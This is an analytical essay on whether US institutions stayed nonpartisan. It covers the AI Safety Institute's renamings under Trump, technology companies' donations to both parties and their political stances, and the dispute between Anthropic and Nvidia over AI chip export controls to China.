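On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) credits "the direction of President Trump" in its opening sentence, just as the founding announcement had credited Biden. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." This was a poor description of the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone. It had worked through voluntary agreements and guidelines, and the center kept both.

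The table compares the tasks that the two administrations gave it.

| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing companies' models | Access before and after release, by voluntary agreement | Kept, with a focus on risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidelines and standards | For safety, security and testing | Kept, mainly for security, with help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
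| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Dropped |
| Known impacts of AI | Testing environments to help address them | Dropped |
| Relations with other countries | Coordinating safety work with Britain and other allies | Replaced by resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international standards |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not listed | Added, including tests for hidden backdoors |
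| Relations with industry | Companies as partners alongside universities and civil society | Added: industry's main point of contact in the government |

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

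MacKenzie has the better case on testing. A company that let the institute test whether a model could help with biological weapons in 2024 would have had much the same reason to do so in 2025. Carvao is more convincing on international work, where the center's job changed from cooperating with allies to protecting American companies from foreign rules, including rules those allies might write.

Republicans were also not alone in turning away from "safety". In February 2025, Britain's Labour government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped societal issues such as bias and disinformation from its work. People with quite different politics have therefore chosen to concentrate a small staff on cyberattacks and weapons, and that choice can be defended without mentioning Trump. "Dominance" of international standards and the campaign against "ideological bias"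 would be much harder to defend that way.

### Closer to the White House, 2026

In April 2026, the center hired a director and fired that person within days, according to an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

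In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed anonymous accounts that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of how well a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker. But the administration also withheld its voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. It finished the framework in August, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that it had still not released the document in September.

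By October the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for all AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI" during a briefing on a telecommunications failure that had grounded every flight in the country. The center's second name, with its "standards and innovation", could have suited a president of either party, but the third comes from one president's campaign to rebrand AI, and a successor would have an obvious reason to change it.

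Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI.

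Some people thought this could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, the same as in 2024 and about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that officials would alter or play down its findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, told the Associated Press that the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" carry out policy.

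The technical work continued despite the upheaval. In May 2026 NIST removed the word "Safety" from the consortium's name and asked for new members. According to FedScoop, the consortium's six new task groups would cover subjects including risks and impacts, the biases of generative tools, and chemical and biological security. Some of these subjects had disappeared from the official wording in 2025.

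One project continued through all three of the institute's names. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, announced a partnership with the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and published the first result in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models often answered questions they had recognized as potentially dangerous. That finding favors neither party and would have been just as useful to the Biden administration.

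### Obeying a government and belonging to one

Both organizations had to deal with the US Commerce Department. In 2019, IEEE asked the department what its rule meant, got the answer it wanted and returned to its old practice within days. The AI Safety Institute was part of the department, so in 2025 it could not appeal its new instructions or move abroad to avoid them.

That difference makes it unfair to judge the two by one standard. If IEEE had rewritten its mission to promote American dominance, its foreign members would have had good reason to leave. A government office is supposed to take direction from elected officials, and voters would be right to object if its staff kept pursuing Biden's priorities after he left office. Taking its first tasks from Biden did not by itself make the institute partisan, and neither did taking new ones from his successor.

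An office like this can keep its measurements constant. A model that gets 67% of the questions right on a chemistry test should get the same score whoever is president and whichever company built it, and the rival companies that hand over their models need to believe that it will. While the center published its reports, outside experts could check them for signs that it favored a company the White House liked. The center may still be measuring as carefully as it did in 2024, but since the reports stopped, outside experts and labs that suspect otherwise have had no public record to check.

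## Technology companies that give to both parties, 2017–2025

Unlike the AI Safety Institute, which had to follow new instructions when the presidency changed hands, technology companies don't take orders from each new administration. But they want visas, contracts and favorable tax rules from whoever is in office, so every election gives them a reason to adjust. Most of them work with and donate to both parties, which makes them bipartisan but may only mean that they side with whoever governs.

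### The usual method

Technology companies give to both parties mainly through company PACs, which employees and shareholders fund. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in January 2021 that 91% of the Fortune 100 had a PAC, according to a transcript that Microsoft (2021) published. Microsoft's PAC considered whether a politician had a job that affected the company, represented a place where many employees worked, supported its policy goals, and shared its values on diversity and inclusion.

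Where the law allows, companies also give their own money to groups that help elect state officials. In the second half of 2018, Microsoft gave $150,000 to the Democratic Governors Association and $100,000 to the Republican Governors Association. It also gave $25,000 to each party's group for state attorneys general and $25,000 to each party's group for state legislators.

Companies also hire lobbyists from both parties. In 2012, when Barack Obama was president, Google chose Susan Molinari, a former Republican congresswoman, to run its Washington office.

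Companies often leave positions that would anger one party to a trade association, which can fight a bill in its own name while its members avoid publicity. Microsoft states in its principles, last amended in August 2025, that paying dues to a group does not mean endorsing all its positions. The company bars these groups from using its money for independent expenditures, and it publishes how much of its larger dues payments goes to lobbying. An outsider can therefore learn that Microsoft helped pay for an association's lobbying, but not whether Microsoft agreed with the association's position.

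### What the money buys

Smith was frank about the PAC's purpose. Politicians hold dinners and weekend retreats, he explained, and "You have to write a check, and then you're invited". Microsoft's lobbyists spend their evenings and weekends at these events. When Smith later calls a member of Congress about an employee's green card or a privacy bill, the member may remember that Microsoft's people "have always shown up for me at my events."

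Andrew Mayersohn, a researcher at the Center for Responsive Politics, gave a similar explanation in The Markup's *Big Tech's Year of Big Political Spending* (2020). Even the largest contribution a PAC can legally give a candidate is a tiny fraction of what a competitive campaign costs. Mayersohn doubted that companies expected to swing elections, unlike the AI super PACs of 2026, which hoped to. Companies give to incumbents because they need to talk to them.

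Official totals fit this account. According to the FEC's *PAC Contributions to Candidates* (2025), corporate PACs gave candidates $152.6 million in the 2023–24 cycle, 94% of it to incumbents. Presidential candidates received only $27,402. Republicans controlled the House and received 58% of the PACs' contributions to the two parties' candidates there, while Democrats controlled the Senate and received 62%. The Senate figure overstates the effect of holding power, because more Democratic than Republican seats were up for election. Among Senate candidates who were not incumbents, Republicans received three times as much as Democrats. Companies may have preferred those Republicans or expected them to win.

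Two academic studies help separate access from other motives for giving. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall (2014) compared candidates who had barely won a seat with candidates who had barely lost. Narrowly winning a seat raised the party's share of donations there by 20 to 25 percentage points at the next election, mostly because of donors seeking access. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random half that the people attending were campaign donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told they would be meeting donors. Those donors were individuals, so the result may not apply exactly to a company PAC.

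Evidence that the money buys votes is much weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes, and in three cases out of four the contributions had either no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. But access can matter without changing a recorded vote, since a lobbyist may get a clause removed before the vote.

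### Microsoft's PAC and Microsoft's employees

According to The Spokesman-Review, Microsoft and its employees gave almost nothing to politicians before the government's 1998 antitrust case against the company. Microsoft then opened a lobbying office in Washington, formed a PAC and became one of the larger corporate donors.

Microsoft's PAC gave more to Democrats in the 2008 and 2010 cycles, while Democrats controlled Congress. After 63 new Republicans won House seats in 2010, it gave more to Republicans, according to KUOW's *Political Donations From 3 Big Washington Employers Favor GOP*. Boeing and Amazon made the same switch. The political scientist Todd Donovan told the station that the change was probably not ideological and depended on "who is controlling things and who can help you."

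Microsoft's employees did not switch parties. In 2012, people connected with the company gave $815,536 to Obama and $213,438 to the Republican nominee, Mitt Romney, so 79% went to Obama. Across all races, 69% of Microsoft-linked money went to Democrats. That total included the PAC's Republican-leaning gifts, so the Democratic share of employees' own giving must have been higher.

In the 2019–20 cycle, when Republicans held the Senate and the White House and Democrats held the House, the PAC gave $465,000 (57%) to Republican candidates for federal office and $355,500 to Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2021). Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* reported that employees and their families had so far given $1.1 million (93%) to Kamala Harris and $88,000 to Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race.

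Other technology companies show the same gap. In the 2020 cycle, the PACs of Google, Amazon and Facebook each split their money almost evenly between the parties, but 77% of employee donations at Amazon and Facebook and 88% at Google went to Democrats.

A critic on either side can use these numbers selectively. For the 2012 cycle, KUOW reported that Microsoft's donations favored Republicans, while The Spokesman-Review reported that the company had given "decidedly more money to Democrats". Both were accurate, but KUOW counted only the PAC's donations and The Spokesman-Review included employees' donations as well. Before the 2018 midterms, Fox News' *Google, Facebook and Twitter staffs splurge on Democrats ahead of midterms* put the employees' donations in its headline, although it also reported that the Google and Facebook PACs had together given $607,000 to Democrats and $538,000 to Republicans.

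A balanced PAC does little to reassure Republicans who look at who works at the company. In a 2020 Pew survey, 69% of Republicans said that major technology companies favored liberal views over conservative ones. Disputes over which posts social networks removed probably explain more of that figure than donations do, but employees' donations gave Republicans some numerical evidence for their suspicion.

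Giving to both parties also causes trouble inside the company, because a largely Democratic workforce funds the gifts to Republicans. Microsoft suspended its PAC's donations in July 2019 after employees complained, and resumed them in October with advice from an employee group, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft resumes political spending despite ongoing employee concerns*. The PAC's receipts fell from $2.23 million in the 2012 cycle to $1.04 million in the 2024 cycle, according to ProPublica's pages for those cycles. Employees' objections may account for some of the decline, though nobody has measured how much.

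### The 2017 brief against the travel ban

On January 27, 2017, a week into his first term, Trump suspended entry to the United States for citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries. The attorneys general of Washington and Minnesota, both Democrats, sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the order. On February 5, 97 companies, including Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, filed a joint brief supporting the states in the appeals court. More than 20 others soon joined. Amazon did not sign because it was already a witness for Washington State.

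The companies told the court that the order broke immigration law, departed from decades of predictable rules, and made it harder to recruit abroad and send employees on trips. They named no party and did not ask anyone to vote differently. They had a direct interest, since Microsoft alone had 76 employees from the seven countries on temporary work visas.

Democrats welcomed the brief. Some Republican senators, including John McCain, also criticized the order, but a Pew survey that month found that about eight in ten Republicans approved of it and nearly nine in ten Democrats disapproved. The companies had sided with two Democratic officials against a Republican president on an issue that divided the public by party. The appeals court refused to reinstate the ban, but the Supreme Court upheld a later version in 2018.

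The brief is still good evidence of independence because signing it was risky. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and a company that only wanted access would have kept quiet. Technology companies did not challenge only Republicans. Microsoft had sued Obama's Justice Department in 2016 over orders that stopped it from telling customers about government searches of their data. Signing together did reduce the risk, since Trump could not easily single out one company among more than a hundred. By June, the heads of Apple, Amazon and Microsoft were at the White House for a meeting on modernizing government technology.

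### The suspensions after January 6, 2021

In early January 2021, Smith signed a letter urging Congress to certify Joe Biden's victory. According to ITPro's *Microsoft employees criticize the company's political donations*, employees responded by pointing to the PAC's gifts to politicians who opposed the result. After a mob attacked the Capitol on January 6, 147 Republicans in Congress still voted to object to some of Biden's electoral votes.

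Microsoft halted its PAC's donations, as companies often do at the start of a new Congress, but also began a review. Smith said that 80% of the PAC's donations over four years had gone to members who voted to uphold the election result and 20% to those who did not. Microsoft held six meetings with about 300 employees, and on February 5 announced it would give nothing to the objectors for the rest of the 2022 election cycle. The ban also covered state officials and organizations that had supported overturning the election. In the email *Changes to political giving*, Microsoft's head of US government affairs wrote that the steps would be "too much or too little" for some employees (Humphries, 2021). Amazon, Intel and Cisco also stopped giving to objectors.

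Some of the company's critics thought this was too little. GeekWire reported that Jon DeVaan, a former Microsoft executive, wanted a permanent ban on donations to objectors who did not recant, and that the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump conservatives, had threatened a campaign against the company over Smith's remarks. Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, said "Not at all" when asked whether companies' decisions worried him as a fundraiser.

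Microsoft's rule did not mention party. Its stated reason was that the objectors had "undermined American democracy", and a Democrat who did the same would presumably have lost the money too. But every objector was a Republican, and they made up about two-thirds of the party's House members. The company also created a fund for groups working on voting rights and campaign finance reform, subjects that divided the parties. A month later, a bill covering both passed the House without a Republican vote. Nature's criteria for endorsements also did not mention party, and they had the same weakness.

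The suspension carried little political risk when it began. Democrats had just won the presidency and the Senate and still held the House, so the objectors had little power to help or hurt a company. Axios' *Microsoft ends donations to lawmakers who refused to certify election* (2021) warned that regular giving might resume after the 2022 cycle. Republicans then won the House, and many objectors became committee chairs.

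Microsoft's PAC later resumed funding the objectors. According to a list compiled by the newsletter Citation Needed, it gave $10,000 in April 2025 to the campaign of Mike Johnson, an objector who had become Speaker of the House. Later that year it gave $5,000 each to the political committees of Senators Ted Cruz and Rick Scott, and $2,500 to the campaign of Representative Jim Jordan, who had also objected. Microsoft broke no promise, because it had set an end date for the suspension from the start. But it had said that opposing the result "should have consequences", and there were few for politicians who waited out the two years.

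### Gifts to the 2025 inauguration

A president-elect's inaugural committee pays for the ceremonies and parties, and companies may give it any amount. A gift made after the election cannot help anyone win, so its most likely purpose is goodwill.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, each gave $1 million personally. Microsoft had given $500,000 to Trump's inauguration in 2017 and the same to Biden's in 2021, and Google had given $285,000 to each. Meta had given to neither. The 2025 inaugural committee raised about $239 million, more than twice the previous record, so companies in many industries had increased their gifts.

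The donors described the gifts as support for a civic event or for American technology. Google mentioned its livestream of the inauguration, and Altman said he was eager to help keep the country ahead in AI. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet, wrote to the companies accusing them of trying to buy favor with the new administration. Altman replied that nobody had sent him such a letter when he gave to Democrats. Trump said everyone had fought him in his first term and now everyone wanted to be his friend. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, said Trump had broken the oligarchs and they had surrendered.

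Altman had a point, because donors who give to Democrats seldom hear from Democratic senators about it. Microsoft and Google have a better defense than Meta because they had donated to the inaugurations of presidents from both parties, but their larger gifts in 2025 are harder to explain as habit. Some executives preferred Trump's policies. Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Biden's approach to regulating cryptocurrencies and AI had alienated some in the industry, although about 80% of the sector's donations in the last cycle still went to Democrats.

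### Neutrality or alignment with whoever governs

The companies defend giving to both parties by saying they have to deal with whoever voters elect. Microsoft argues that it will rarely agree with any candidate on everything and that progress requires engaging "with candidates who hold a range of views." It forbids contributions in return for an official act. A spokeswoman summed up its approach in Reuters' *Microsoft quietly prepares to avoid spotlight under Biden*: "we'll partner where we can, we'll stand apart where we should."

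The defense mostly holds for donations. A PAC that favors whichever party controls Congress has no lasting loyalty to either. Microsoft's PAC does not simply favor the party in power, either. Between the start of 2025 and spring 2026, while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, it gave $120,000 to the Democrats' three national committees and $45,000 to the Republicans' three. It also gave $30,000 to a fund for Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican conference. But a policy of giving to incumbents favors people who already have power, and a challenger from either party can fairly object to it.

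The second half of the spokeswoman's sentence is harder to defend. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which large technology companies use heavily to hire foreign engineers. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, sued the next month, and none of those companies was a plaintiff. The order let the government exempt individual companies, which gave each of them a reason to ask quietly for an exemption instead of suing. In 2017 they had opposed Trump under their own names over the same kind of harm.

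## AI labs and chip export controls under Biden and Trump

The large technology companies kept quiet in 2025 when President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on the visas they rely on. Anthropic, by contrast, asked his administration to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and publicly criticized the decisions that loosened those restrictions. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips, lobbied against the restrictions. Both companies had money at stake and found Republican allies.

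### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive goods that require a license for export to certain countries. It lists AI chips by performance, so a fast chip needs a license for China and a slower version may not. The controls also cover chips that never pass through the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors using some American technology, and the U.S. government claims authority over where they go on that basis.

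Other controls cover the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML produces the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to block their sale to China.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the case for controls in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Advanced AI needs electricity, skilled researchers and computing power. Chhabra conceded that China was far ahead on electricity, having added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. China also trains far more scientists and engineers. It lagged badly only in chips. The best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers probably produced a hundred times as many of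 them.

More computing power has generally made models more capable, so a country short of chips should fall behind. Chhabra called access to chips, and to the tools for making them, the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Much of the argument depends on that access being controllable, since Washington can do nothing about Chinese power stations.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the controls defeat their own purpose. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales to China help pay for Nvidia's research, and Chinese developers who use its chips write software that runs on them. If Nvidia can't sell there, those developers buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which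 get the revenue and practice they need to catch up.

Another objection is that smuggling gets some of the chips to Chinese labs anyway, while American companies lose lawful sales. Chhabra also admitted that Chinese labs make up for part of their chip shortage by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger American one, and so stay "right on our heels." A skeptic could fairly ask what three years of controls had achieved. Chhabra said the important question was where the United States would be without them. That is a reasonable question, but no experiment can answer it.

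### From the 2022 rules to Biden's "diffusion" rule

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules, with support from both parties in Congress. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a chip with less raw computing power that fell just within the limits.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licensing and also controlled some AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Countries in the middle tier faced caps on how many chips they could buy. Nvidia called the rule misguided and praised Trump's first term. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, Trump's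 former deputy national security adviser, published an article urging the incoming president to be tough on chip exports.

In February, the new administration asked for advice on an AI "action plan", and in March Anthropic urged it to go further than Biden had. The H20 could still reach China without a license, and Anthropic said Trump had an opportunity to "close this loophole", as Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* reported. The diffusion rule also let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a license. Anthropic said smugglers could exploit this and asked the government to lower the number. It also called for more BIS enforcement funding and for agreements with foreign governments before their countries could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.

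Anthropic asked the Trump administration to tighten the Biden administration's diffusion rule. In its own submission, OpenAI also favored keeping advanced chips from China, but it put more weight on winning foreign customers for American AI and wanted more countries included in the rule's top tier.

At the end of April, Anthropic defended the diffusion rule again and said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia accused the company of telling "tall tales". Within two weeks, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, after the industry and American allies protested, and promised a replacement.

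### The H20 reversal

Anthropic briefly got what it wanted on the H20. The administration halted exports in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

The White House published its action plan on July 23, and Anthropic responded the same day. It praised the plan's proposals on energy permits, government use of AI and safety research, as well as the continued work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. But it said it was "concerned" about the H20 decision. Anthropic conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw power than the H20, but said no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. Bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering questions, and the newest models improve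 when they get more computing power at that stage. Anthropic also said Huawei struggled to produce enough chips, citing testimony by Trump's commerce officials Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler.

OpenAI was less supportive of the controls. That August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his instinct was that chip controls don't work, because China could build its own factories or find other workarounds. The two leading American labs therefore disagreed in public, although both faced the same Chinese competitors.

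### The H200

Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that autumn. On December 2, 2025, Chhabra told the Senate subcommittee that the administration had been right to keep Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, out of China, and should also block sales of anything close to it, such as the older H200. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers.

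The policy officially changed in January 2026, when BIS began to review H200 applications case by case. The government collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the decision partly to months of lobbying by Huang. Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

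Commerce officials wanted the sales to go through. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* says that Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Even so, Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was now restricting the sales. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it let the first deliveries in only under its own import licenses and required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25,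 then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

These events partly undercut Huang's argument. American sales could keep China dependent on American chips only if Beijing wanted the chips, and it turned most of them away. In July 2025 Anthropic had predicted that exports would "not divert" China's leaders from self-reliance. Nvidia's defenders can answer that Beijing had learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers, which may well be true. James reports that Chinese-made chips have taken over the home market, but import limits would produce that result regardless of the chips' quality. Demand for computing power in China is still growing, and several large companies were glad to get about 10,000 H200s each.

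### The November 2026 rule

The administration changed direction again in mid-November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centers, which the controls on physical shipments did not prevent. The new rule requires a license for chips going to any data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. It also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals most of Biden's diffusion rule, 18 months after the administration stopped enforcing it.

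Chhabra had asked for controls on remote access in December 2025, as had many members of Congress, but a scandal probably did more than any filing to bring them about. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Huang had just resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, although Nvidia soon reinstated him. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticized the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed. Trump told reporters, "I understand both sides of it" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

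### What changed in Anthropic's wording

The table compares Anthropic's three filings.

| Date | Request on chips | How Anthropic put it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Control the H20, lower the diffusion rule's no-license threshold, and fund enforcement | An opportunity for Trump to "close this loophole" |
| July 2025 | Restore the controls on the H20 | Sales would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance" |
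| December 2025 | Keep Blackwell and H200-class chips from China, and restrict remote access | Relaxing the controls would be "strategic folly" |

Anthropic's core request was the same in all three filings, as was its main reason: it asked the government to deny China chips that China could not make in quantity itself. It objected to the administration's choices in July and tried to prevent another in December, when a company that only wanted the administration's favor would have dropped the subject.

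Anthropic did stop defending Biden's diffusion rule. It had called the rule a foundation for further policy in March and had argued for it in public less than three months before the July statement, but the rule does not appear in the July or December filings. The administration had abandoned the rule by then, so the omission may only have been practical. Anthropic had also begun to use the administration's language. Lutnick had used "dominance" to describe the renamed AI Safety Institute's work on international standards, and in December Chhabra promised to help "maintain and extend American dominance in AI."

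Chhabra was also more generous to Republicans than to Democrats. In the testimony, Chhabra credited Trump's first administration with "vital actions" against Chinese chipmakers, said Biden's had not been "decisive or rapid enough", and cited Bill Clinton's support for China's entry into the World Trade Organization as a past mistake. Chhabra had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, so this was partly a criticism of Chhabra's own former office. It was also sensible for a former Biden official to say this to a Republican chairman.

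Anthropic dropped the parts of its position that the new government disliked most but kept asking for the rest, so it did not become partisan by abandoning its position to please that government. Its reasons would have applied equally under Biden. However, all three filings date from Trump's second term, and criticizing Biden in December 2025 carried very little risk, so the filings can't show whether Anthropic would have told a sitting Democratic president that the controls were too weak.

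### A dispute among Republicans

Support for chip controls does not seem to have divided the parties, so Anthropic's campaign for them probably did not help one party over the other. Republicans sponsored or championed the main bills in Congress, and the strongest opposition also came from Republicans, in the White House and the Commerce Department.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads the effort to limit chip sales. In 2025, his Gain AI Act nearly became part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill that Congress always passes. Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove it. In July 2026, Banks got a new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's version of the next NDAA, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to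 control remote access to chips.

By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three measures to the NDAA. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
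- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, publicly supporting the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three. So do Republican senators well known for hostility to China, including Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, who have written parts of the Overwatch package along with Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control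 law now*, 2026). Banks has started calling the bill "SI Overwatch", after the president's preferred name for AI.

Scott then opened a hearing at which both parties questioned Huang. Nineteen months after Nvidia had mocked Anthropic's account of smuggling, Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had obeyed the rules. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that Huang had been arrogant rather than naive, and Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Trump had called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, in case he refused to testify.

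Nvidia's position seemed to be changing. That week it announced it would require some foreign customers to install software that can track its chips. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang did not recall saying so.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas who works for neither Trump nor Nvidia, argued in a conservative outlet that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defense bill because they would harm the American industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Democrats also had a party interest in the subject. When Trump met Xi in September 2026, Warren joined Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Andy Kim of New Jersey at a news conference to press the president over China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate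 rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). At the December hearing, Warren asked why "our government let him do that", referring to Huang (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Democrats can use chip sales to attack Trump, but they can't easily use them against Republicans generally. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey published the same day as the hearing, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. On this subject, an organization can criticize a Republican president and stay on good terms with many Republican senators.

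### Lobbying totals

Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $2 million, compared with $1.2 million for OpenAI, $2.69 million for Microsoft, $3.57 million for Google and $5.99 million for Meta. Anthropic disclosed export controls as one of its main lobbying subjects. For OpenAI, Axios lists copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, which suggests chips were a lower priority there.

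Companies report which subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much it spent lobbying on chips. Part of the increase in its spending in 2026 probably went to defending itself, since the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models that June. Banks's figure for Nvidia, if roughly right, is probably also a total for the year rather than the cost of fighting one bill, but even that would be well above Anthropic's total for 2025.

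### Does the position serve Anthropic's business?

Anthropic stands to gain from the controls it recommends. Chinese labs sell competing models, often at much lower prices, and would find it harder to keep up with fewer chips. Any chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is available to American buyers, and Anthropic needs a great many chips. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused the company of seeking regulatory capture, though his complaint was mainly about state regulation.

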